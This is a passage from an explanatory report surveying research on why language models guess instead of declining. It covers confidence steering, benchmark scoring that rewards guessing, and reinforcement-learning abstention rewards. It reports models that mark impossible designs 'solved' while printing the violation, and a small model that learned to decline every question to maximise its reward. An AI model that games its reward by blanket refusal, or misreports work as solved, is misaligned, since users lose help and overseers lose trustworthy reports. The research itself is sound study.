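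When the commitment-promoting group was removed, flips from declining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered flips in the other direction (3.4%), although the models should have declined more often without it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this group also carries much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. It is therefore too simple to say that components in the early layers promote answering and those in the late layers weakly suppress it.

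The circuit contains information the models do not use. A small classifier trained on the circuit's contributions made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 points better than the sign of Δ, and reduced unnecessary declines from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit averaged 69%, no better than Δ. But HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's full activations, averaged 79%, so builders can get most of the benefit without locating the circuit. The study covers only unanswerable questions and does not explain wrong answers to questions that have an answer.

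### Does confidence drive the decision?

Questions with a known answer were the subject of a Google DeepMind study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned short factual questions into multiple-choice ones with four options. Their experiment had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, after correcting the probabilities on a separate set of questions so that they better matched observed accuracy. They also asked the model to rate its confidence in words.
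2. The same questions came back with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the model's internal activity and counted how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated percentage.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second phase, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. The corrected probability from the first phase was a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than question difficulty, topic or the availability of relevant documents. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain at a confidence of about 77%, which the researchers call its implicit threshold. That threshold would suit an error penalty of about 3.3 points under the penalty rule.

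However, GPT-4o did not apply the threshold strictly. If it had answered only when its confidence was above 77%, and if the corrected probabilities were accurate, more than 77% of its answers should have been right. Only 69.1% were, 5.4 percentage points more than when it had to answer everything. The option to abstain raised its total score only if each error lost more than about 1.5 points. Confidence clearly influenced whether it answered, but the effect was gradual and rather noisy.

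For the third phase, the team used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose activations are open to inspection. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and separately over 25 on which it favoured an answer only slightly. The difference between the averages is a steering vector, which researchers can add to the activations while the model runs. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, on 66.5% when the team subtracted the vector at full strength, and on 7.0% when they added it.

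This is stronger causal evidence than a probe can provide, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and its behaviour changed as a result. It is less certain what they changed. They selected the questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so the vector may carry a general tendency to answer as well as an estimate of being right. The team attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the answers and the abstain option, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. This division assumes that no unmeasured factor affected the results. The shift in probability is also so close to the decision itself that it does little to separate confidence from willingness to answer.

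Steering the model more strongly towards answering also lowered the share of its answers that were correct, from 59.2% to 53.7%, because it attempted more questions. Adjusting the steering would change how often the model declines without giving it new knowledge.

In the fourth phase, models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but their actual cutoffs differed from the stated ones. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o at 80% confidence had a 50% chance of abstaining when its instructions set a threshold of only 46%. On the same curve, an instruction to answer above 75% confidence would have worked like a threshold of about 96%. Gemma 3 27B barely responded to the prompt written for GPT-4o, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a suitable one. A threshold written into a prompt therefore needs to be tested on the model that will receive it.

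The team also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered. These predicted the model's confidence fairly well but its correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59. At least on these questions, the researchers found no right answer stored in the activations that the model was failing to use.

### What stated confidence reports

Developers who cannot see a model's token probabilities often ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. In the DeepMind experiments, the model's stated confidence predicted whether it would abstain, even after controlling for token probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026) followed up this result in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

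Four models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence without being told they would face a further decision. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the earlier rating predicted that choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Ratings on a ten-step verbal scale predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted the later choice better in every test, by a median of 0.13. Token probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 and, in most tests, predicted the choice about equally well.

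Kumaran tested whether this gap might arise only because a model forms a rough estimate of being right, reports it, and later decides by comparing the same estimate with a threshold. In that case, the report would match the decision better than the truth. To check, Kumaran removed from the ratings everything that the token probabilities could predict. The remainder had almost no relation to correctness but still predicted the decision. The gap between commitment and correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

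So when a model says "I'm 90% sure", that is better evidence that it will stand by its answer than that the answer has a 90% chance of being right. With an AUROC near 0.55, towards the low end of these results, the pharmacy's threshold would also do very little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Models do not reliably become more cautious when they state low confidence, either. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, 2026) found that several leading models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for an error made frequent abstention the best strategy. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, GPT-4o abstained more than its instructions required. How uncertainty affects whether a model answers seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording of the task.

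### Impossible beams and disks

Engineering allows a cleaner test of whether recognising a problem leads a model to decline, because physics sets exact limits. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote problems about steel beams, which collapse above a certain load, and spinning turbine disks, which burst above a certain speed. Two independent solvers calculated each design's limit, and the researchers then set the load or speed a known percentage above or below it.

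In one example, a problem about a beam states a load factor of 2.211, about 30% above the limit of 1.701. The model has to supply four quantities. Three do not depend on the stated load and have valid answers. The fourth, the bending moment left in the beam after the load is removed, has no valid value because the beam would have collapsed. A single label, "solved" or "cannot solve", covers the whole reply, so the correct response is "cannot solve".

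Yang and Wang made 4,860 calls to twelve models. The table gives results for seven of them when the prompt did not warn that some designs were impossible. A call that produced no usable reply counts as a failure to reject.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected | Valid designs rejected | Limits calculated accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
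| GPT-6-Astra (OpenAI) | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 19 of 20 | 10 of 18 | 18 of 38 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 38 | 9 of 10 |

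The best models had no difficulty, so the failure is not inherent in language models. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond their collapse limit, although each could calculate that limit precisely when asked for it alone. The typical error in that calculation was at most 0.014% for each of the twelve models. These three models accepted 74 impossible designs in the main test, and in 27 of those cases the model stated or printed the violation in its reply and still reported "solved".

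The clearest comparison used new designs and stated every assumption. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected all 20 it received. Neither rejected a valid design. When asked to solve the same problems in full and told to report "cannot solve" if any quantity had no valid value, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the 40 impossible designs and Gemini accepted 6 of the 20.

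Yang and Wang tested several explanations for the difference:

- **Ambiguous wording.** Stating the assumptions in the original beam problems raised Opus 5's rejections only from 0 to 5 of 20. Of the 15 beams it still accepted, 13 came with a statement that the load was impossible.
- **Reluctance to discard valid answers.** If this were the reason, Opus 5 should reject fewer designs as the number of valid quantities in the question rises. It rejected more, 18 of 20 with three valid quantities against 14 of 20 with none.
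- **The format of the reply.** Giving each quantity its own label raised rejections from 3 to 14 of 20 on the original beams, but brought no consistent gain on new designs.
- **Weak calculation.** A Python tool made no detectable difference. In 22 of Opus 5's 28 accepted replies with the tool, its code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

Results improved in some cases when the prompt awarded 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 9 for a wrong one, which makes answering worthwhile only above 0.9 confidence. With this prompt, Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, and rejected no valid ones. But Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, rejected 16 of 20 valid beams under the same prompt.

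These experiments show that the form of the request affects whether a model declines, since only the request changed. They do not show what happened inside the model. The feasibility question was a separate call, so a model that gave a full answer without mentioning the limit may never have made the comparison. Replies that print the violation are better evidence that the model failed to act on it, though Yang and Wang sorted them with an automatic rule that no human checked. Software that relies on the word "solved" could ask the model the feasibility question before requesting a full answer, which the researchers suggest but have not tested.

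### Videos that hide the outcome

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) combines a test of behaviour with probes and steering, so it can connect a model's failure to decline with the internal activity behind it. It uses a physics simulator to make 1,404 matched pairs of questions about videos. In one video of a pair, the viewer can see how a collision ends or where a die comes to rest. In the other, a wall blocks the view or the clip stops too early to tell. Some pairs keep the clear video and change the question instead, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that does not appear.

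The score is the share of clear cases answered correctly, multiplied by the difference between the rates of declining on unanswerable and clear cases. A model that always declines or never declines scores 0. Of 16 vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 0.292. It declined about half of the unanswerable cases. The models predate the current generation, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest systems.

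When instructed to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a reduced reasoning budget declined 89% of the blocked-view cases, up from 22%. This guided prompting raised its overall score from 0.197 to 0.568 without lowering its accuracy on clear videos. As with the beams, the models could often respond appropriately when the request drew attention to the possibility that the question couldn't be answered.

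Pramono and colleagues then trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model whose activations they could read. A probe trained on blocked views reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions with false premises, so it had probably not just learned to detect a wall. A further check used only cases in which the model had given a confident, unfounded answer, each paired with its clear version. The AUROC was still 0.87, so the activations differed even when the behaviour was the same. These are among the best results, and in one of the twelve transfers in this model the AUROC was only 0.57. The researchers also reported the best-performing layer for each test, which inflates the figures.

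They also computed the average difference in activations between unanswerable and clear cases and used it as a steering vector. With the guided prompt, adding the vector raised Qwen's rate of declining clear videos from 11% to 54%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on unanswerable ones from 67% to 32%. With the ordinary prompt, adding it raised declines on clear videos only from 0% to 1%, as if the prompt had ruled out declining. In LLaVA-Video-7B, another open model, declines rose from 13% to 50% under the ordinary prompt. The vector clearly influences declining, but adding it to clear videos causes errors, and the experiment does not show that steering would help the models choose which questions to decline.

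Reasoning in writing before answering had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of declining unanswerable cases by 4 to 13 percentage points. But on several of the tests, the reasoning version of a larger Qwen model declined less often than the version without reasoning. In 24% of the examined cases where the reasoning version gave an unfounded answer, it had first expressed doubt. Pramono and colleagues suggest that that version's training may have rewarded fluent, committed reasoning without penalising speculation, but they did not test this.

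## Why do models guess anyway, and can training teach them to decline?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a mathematical case for the suspicion that training rewards committed answers, and traces guessing to the way developers train and test models. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

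### Errors from error-free text

Pretraining adjusts a model until the probabilities it gives to texts are close to how often such texts occur. A model could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only reciting documents from an error-free training set, but neither model would fit the data well. The reciting model, for example, would give zero probability to every true sentence missing from its training set.

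Kalai and colleagues link writing to an easier task, judging whether a finished text is valid, to show that even a well-fitted model makes errors. Let *V* be the set of plausible texts that are valid and *E* the set of plausible texts that contain an error, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. Half the items in the judging task are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as the judge by accepting texts it gives a probability above 1/|*E*| and rejecting the rest.

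If *g* is the probability that the model writes an error, and *m* is the share of items it misjudges, then

*g* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the judging task, in which each error accounts for only 1/(2|*E*|) of the items. If the model accepts an error as valid, it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it writes the text at least twice as often as it appears in the task.

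The model can also wrongly reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts below the cutoff make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the items in the task. A well-fitted model also places about 30% of its own probability below the cutoff. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so together they take up at most |*V*|/|*E*|, which is small, and the rest goes to errors.

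The correction |*V*|/|*E*| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The correction *δ* measures how well the model fits the data, as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the total that the training distribution gives them. Kalai and colleagues argue that *δ* is usually small after pretraining, because a model that gave these texts too much or too little probability could improve its fit simply by scaling that probability up or down.

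Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text. Setting aside "I don't know" for now, one date is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects every date when used as a judge. It is right about the errors but wrong about the true birthday, which makes up half the task, so *m* is 0.5. No date lies above the cutoff, so *δ* is 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

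Besides lacking facts, a model may misjudge because it is badly suited to a task. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to models processing text as tokens instead of letters, which makes counting letters awkward however much text a model has seen.

### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory gives a figure that one could in principle calculate from the training data. The singleton rate *s* is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by *N*, the number of training examples. If *k* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, then with a probability of at least 99%,

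*g* ≥ *s* − 2/*k* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. How far the guaranteed minimum falls below 20% depends on the size of the training data. With 364 wrong dates per person, 100 million training examples and *δ* at 0, the corrections lower the minimum by 2 percentage points, to 18%. With one million examples, they lower it by more than 12 points, to below 8%.

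Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts are missing from it. The model may still get these facts right, since it may have memorised them. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is roughly a fifth, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a high singleton rate suggests that many user questions will concern facts the training data never included.

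The theorem makes strong assumptions. Every training text must be true, each fact must have only one possible wording, and the correct answers must be random and independent, so that knowing one birthday reveals nothing about another. The questions in the training data must also come from the same distribution as those users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors where it fails. Under the same assumptions, they construct a learning procedure whose error rate exceeds the singleton rate by at most 13/√*N*, so the bound is close to the best possible. They report that experiments published by Miao and Kearns in 2026 largely corroborate the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

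A model can still be inaccurate when the singleton rate is low. Books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as authors' websites and other works' reference lists, yet models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database would.

### Why a finished system can avoid these errors

The bound applies to models that closely match their training text, and later training can break that match. Suppose developers teach the model to answer "I don't know" when asked for the missing birthday. The model then makes no error on that question. It gives all its probability to a reply that has zero probability under the training distribution, so *δ* rises from 0 to 1 and the bound falls below zero.

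Kalai and colleagues therefore say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated, by which they mean that its replies should differ from the training text. The assistant's stated confidence can still match its accuracy, which is the ordinary sense of being well calibrated.

According to their analysis, which already allows for examples of "I don't know" in the pretraining text, adding such examples would not be enough to teach a model to decline. This is probably because the examples record what their writers did not know. An obituary writer who knew a birthday would have stated it, so a model that never saw the obituary has no example of declining to give that date.

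### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks and tend to keep the changes that raise the scores. Kalai and colleagues prove that when a benchmark gives 0 for both errors and declining, guessing never scores worse than declining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential evaluations, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (programming). Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses a language model to grade chat replies out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

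The choice of score affects how two OpenAI models rank. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the questions alone and then with an added note that errors carried no penalty.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
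| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that grading is a major reason hallucination persists. Their survey shows that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how strongly that reward has shaped commercial models. GPT-5-mini is hard to reconcile with a strong version of their claim, because OpenAI produced a model that declined most of these questions even though popular benchmarks gave no credit for declining.

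### Stating the penalty in the question

As a remedy, they propose an open rubric, which states the scoring scheme in the question. The prompt might give the penalty for an error or the equivalent credit for declining. Developers could add such a rubric to the benchmarks they already use, which matters because separate hallucination tests have rarely appeared on leaderboards.

An open rubric lets a cautious model keep its accuracy on tests where guessing makes sense. Once GPT-5-mini was told that errors carried no penalty, it almost stopped declining and overtook o4-mini. The rubric also exposes overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties of up to 9 points. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Withholding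 an answer when two attempts disagreed lowered accuracy on ordinary questions but raised scores under the open rubric.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to real use. The pharmacy's customers will not add that a wrong dose carries a 99-point penalty. The pharmacy could write the penalty into the assistant's standing instructions, but the model might not apply it accurately, as the DeepMind experiments showed. An open rubric also does not test whether a model can work out for itself that a mistake about a dose matters more than one about a coffee machine.

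### Labelling questions as unknown

Developers can also train a model to decline when it hasn't been told the penalty for a wrong answer. R-Tuning, a 2023 method, did this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. It identified questions that the model could not answer, replaced their answers with "I don't know", and trained the model on the result.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model guess more often. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on correct answers to factual questions. When the model had no access to documents, its average rate of wrong answers on four question sets rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, while correct answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. The model had learned to answer every question, including those it had no information about.

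R-Tuning reduced wrong answers to 33.5% in the same test, but it also reduced correct answers to 19.9%. In their version of R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues had the model answer each training question 256 times and marked the question as unknown if every answer was wrong.

Such labels describe the model as it was before training. If the model later learns to answer a question, perhaps because it gets better at reading the documents supplied, the label still marks that question as one to decline. Wei and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they added the labels to their own method, which trains the model with rewards instead of examples. The average score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model changed. This is plausible, but a direct test would compare fixed labels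 with labels updated during training.

### Rewarding an abstention

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to decline without a list of questions it can't answer. The model makes several attempts at each question, software scores them, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. A three-valued reward can give 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *a* points for declining.

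If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it beats declining when

*p* > (1 + *a*)/2.

With an abstention reward of −0.5, the threshold is 0.25, and a model that knew its chances should answer nine of the ten questions in the earlier example. With a reward of 0, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should answer six. With a reward of 0.5, the threshold is 0.75 and it should answer four. If declining earned −1, the same as an error, the model should answer everything.

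Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and training makes attempts that score above the average for a question more likely and those that score below it less likely. A model attempts a question four times, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". If declining earns −1, all four attempts score the same and training favours none of them. If declining earns 0, the average is −0.75, so declining becomes more likely. If two attempts are instead correct, one is wrong and one is "I don't know", the average is 0.25, so declining becomes less likely. Giving 0 for declining can therefore encourage it on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourage it on questions the model usually gets right.

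Wei and colleagues trained models this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with access to retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Declining earns −1, like an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Declining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Declining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
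| Declining earns 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

When declining scored the same as an error, the model almost entirely stopped declining. This directly supports the claim that training a model with right-or-wrong grading leads it to guess, though the evidence comes from a small model.

A reward of 0 halved wrong answers and still increased correct ones, because the model got better at using the documents. On the hardest questions, where almost no method produced a correct answer, the trained model declined 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly the other 15.5%.

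Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for declining over 0.5 or −0.5, but that choice suits their main score, which subtracts one point for each error. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 3.1 points per hundred questions, and the one trained with 0 would score −1.6. A pharmacy that cares far more about errors than about missing answers should train with a higher reward for declining, or choose a method that lets it change the threshold for declining later.

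### Collapse into constant declining

A high abstention reward is safe only if the model can identify the questions it is likely to answer correctly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Before training and without that option, IBM's Granite 2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Alibaba's Qwen 4B answered 67.5%. The table cells for each model give the percentages of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined after training.

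| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When the reward for declining was 0.3, Granite declined every question. A model that is right 46.8% of the time earns an average of −0.06 if it answers everything and 0.3 if it declines everything, so declining everything is an easy way to raise its reward. For Qwen, answering everything earned 0.35 before training, slightly more than declining everything. After training, it earned about 0.50 by choosing which questions to answer.

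Always declining was probably not even Granite's best strategy. The mixture it reached with a reward of 0 would have scored about 0.32 under a reward of 0.3. But that margin is tiny, and the test set had only about 100 questions, so a result near 50% could be off by 10 percentage points by chance.

Training failed in the opposite way on mathematics problems that required the model to write its own answer. Before training, Granite declined only 0.03% of these problems, even when the prompt invited it to. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a reply only if the model sometimes produces it, and here there were almost no abstentions to reward. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, Granite never declined, answering 66% of the problems correctly and 34% wrongly.

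Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on exam questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know", so that it would sometimes abstain when reinforcement learning began. After reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems, with an abstention reward of −0.5, it answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 39%. Compared with skipping the fine-tuning, this reduced wrong answers by 8 percentage points but correct answers by 31. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is nearly four times the reward for a correct one.

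Choosing the unknown questions with R-Tuning did worse here than choosing them at random, with 21.3% correct and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that too many examples of declining, about 60% after the initial fine-tuning, damaged the model before reinforcement learning began. They propose keeping the share at 20% to 30% but have not yet tested this.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An abstention reward builds one threshold into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by training a model to state its probability of being right, which leaves the threshold to whoever uses the model. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), scores an answer with stated confidence *q* as

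reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

A guess with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.27 if the model claims 90% confidence. If it claims 30%, the expected reward is 0.09, the highest available for that guess. In general, a model that accurately states its probability *p* of being right earns *p*² on average. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

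Some other penalties for inaccurate confidence would undermine this. With a logarithmic penalty, a model scores −0.19 on average when it honestly states 50% confidence, but 0 when it deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score and similar bounded penalties can avoid this problem.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training that rewarded only correctness left an average gap of 0.37. RLCR reduced it to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for correctness-only training).

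Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues just prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, the gap fell only to 0.34. After RLCR, a stated confidence of 70% was about right on average, but the model's confidence scores were still only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69.

### Learning to compare reasoning

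Training a model to solve problems may make it less likely to decline, as AbstentionBench also found for reasoning training. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by adding a training stage before reinforcement learning. The model receives a mathematics problem, the correct answer and two attempted solutions. It learns to explain which attempt is more trustworthy, or to say that both are good or both are bad.

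The attempts came from three models of different sizes. In some pairs, a small model reached the right answer and a larger one failed, so that the model being trained could not simply favour the larger model's style. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged each pair eight times, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least five judgements agreed. This produced about 70,000 training examples, none of which taught the model to say "I don't know". The model then went through ordinary mathematics training and reinforcement learning.

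Li and colleagues then ran AbstentionBench without telling the models to abstain and reported an F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the extra stage raised F1 from 60.8 to 66.4 and average accuracy on mathematics from 67.2% to 69.4%. After this stage, the model still declined only 51.8% of the questions it should have declined.

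Part of that gain may come from the additional training. When Li and colleagues trained a control model on a similar number of ordinary mathematics examples, its F1 reached 64.4, 2 points below the model trained with pairwise comparison. At 4 billion parameters, the extra mathematics examples produced a higher F1 than pairwise comparison, 67.0 against 64.5. They also did better at 3 billion, on both abstention and mathematics. Pairwise comparison looks promising for larger models, but the evidence does not support using it at every size.

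Pairwise training reduced the damage from later reinforcement learning. In the 3-billion-parameter model, rewarding correct mathematics answers lowered F1 by 14.9 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 4.9 points after pairwise training. The changes were much smaller in the 14-billion-parameter model, where F1 fell by 1.2 points after ordinary fine-tuning and rose by 0.6 points after pairwise training.

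### Starting from low confidence

Cheon and Paik (2024), researchers at KAIST in South Korea, intervene before a network sees any real data. Their paper, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, identifies the random weights that training usually starts from as one cause of overconfidence. With these weights, an untrained network can be highly confident in predictions that are no better than chance. A network that sorts images into ten categories should begin at about 10% confidence in each.

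Cheon and Paik's remedy for overconfidence is to train the network briefly on random noise with random labels. Because the noise contains nothing to learn, the network's confidence falls towards chance. Ordinary training then raises confidence along with accuracy, and the network remains less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Their paper, *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in April 2026.

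KAIST expects the warm-up to be used in medicine and generative AI, according to its *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*. That expectation does not show that a chatbot will decline the gelatin question. Developers also cannot simply add the warm-up to a finished model, because it comes before all other training. Later training that rewards guessing could undo the benefit, and the evidence from reinforcement learning makes that risk worth testing.

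### Transfer to new subjects

A model that has learned to decline in one subject may decline too much in another. Wei and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training Llama on the factual questions in CRAG. Before this training, Llama solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, so it was declining most of the problems it could solve before. The model trained with the three-valued reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

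The three-valued reward did not transfer evenly, however. Without documents, the same model answered 16.3% of CRAG questions wrongly but 30.9% of Natural Questions. The latter was an improvement on the untrained model's 49.2%, but a builder who had tested only on CRAG would have expected about half as many errors.

Calibration also weakened outside the training subject. The RLCR model's gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on six other question sets, where the model trained only on correctness averaged 0.46. The RLCR model could give high confidence to contradictory answers when it attempted the same question several times.

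How well a trained model abstains can depend on the prompt. Li and colleagues used an abstention reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Its F1 on AbstentionBench was 74.9 when the prompt told it to abstain where necessary, but 62.3 without that instruction. Fine-tuning on about 23,000 examples of declining produced higher F1 scores than pairwise training, but fewer useful answers. Without an instruction to abstain, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on answerable questions was 76.7% after fine-tuning and 85.2% after pairwise training.

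## How can a system be kept within a defined scope?

Training a model to decline questions may also make it decline questions in subjects it handles well. After R-Tuning, for example, Llama declined most of the school mathematics problems it could previously solve. If a product has a single purpose, its builder can instead decide in advance which questions the system will answer. The system then declines the rest without having to estimate whether it knows the answer.

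### Writing the scope down

"Questions about medicines" is too loose a scope for the pharmacy's assistant because it leaves unclear whether the assistant may discuss a cough syrup that only a rival sells, or say whether a rash looks like an allergy. A usable scope specifies the users, subjects, sources and tasks, and how the assistant should handle borderline questions.

| Part of the scope | The pharmacy's rule | A case it settles |
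|---|---|---|
| Users | Customers and carers, not clinicians | A nurse who asks about hospital dosing gets the manufacturer's number |
| Subjects | Medicines the pharmacy sells | The assistant declines to discuss the rival's cough syrup |
| Sources | Current leaflets only | The assistant doesn't comment on a newspaper story about Pelzanol |
| Tasks | Explain a leaflet and calculate a dose from it, but never diagnose | A customer with a rash gets a referral to the pharmacist |
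| The edge | Answer the part within scope, and say where to take the rest | "Can I drink coffee with Pelzanol, and how do I descale the machine?" gets half an answer |

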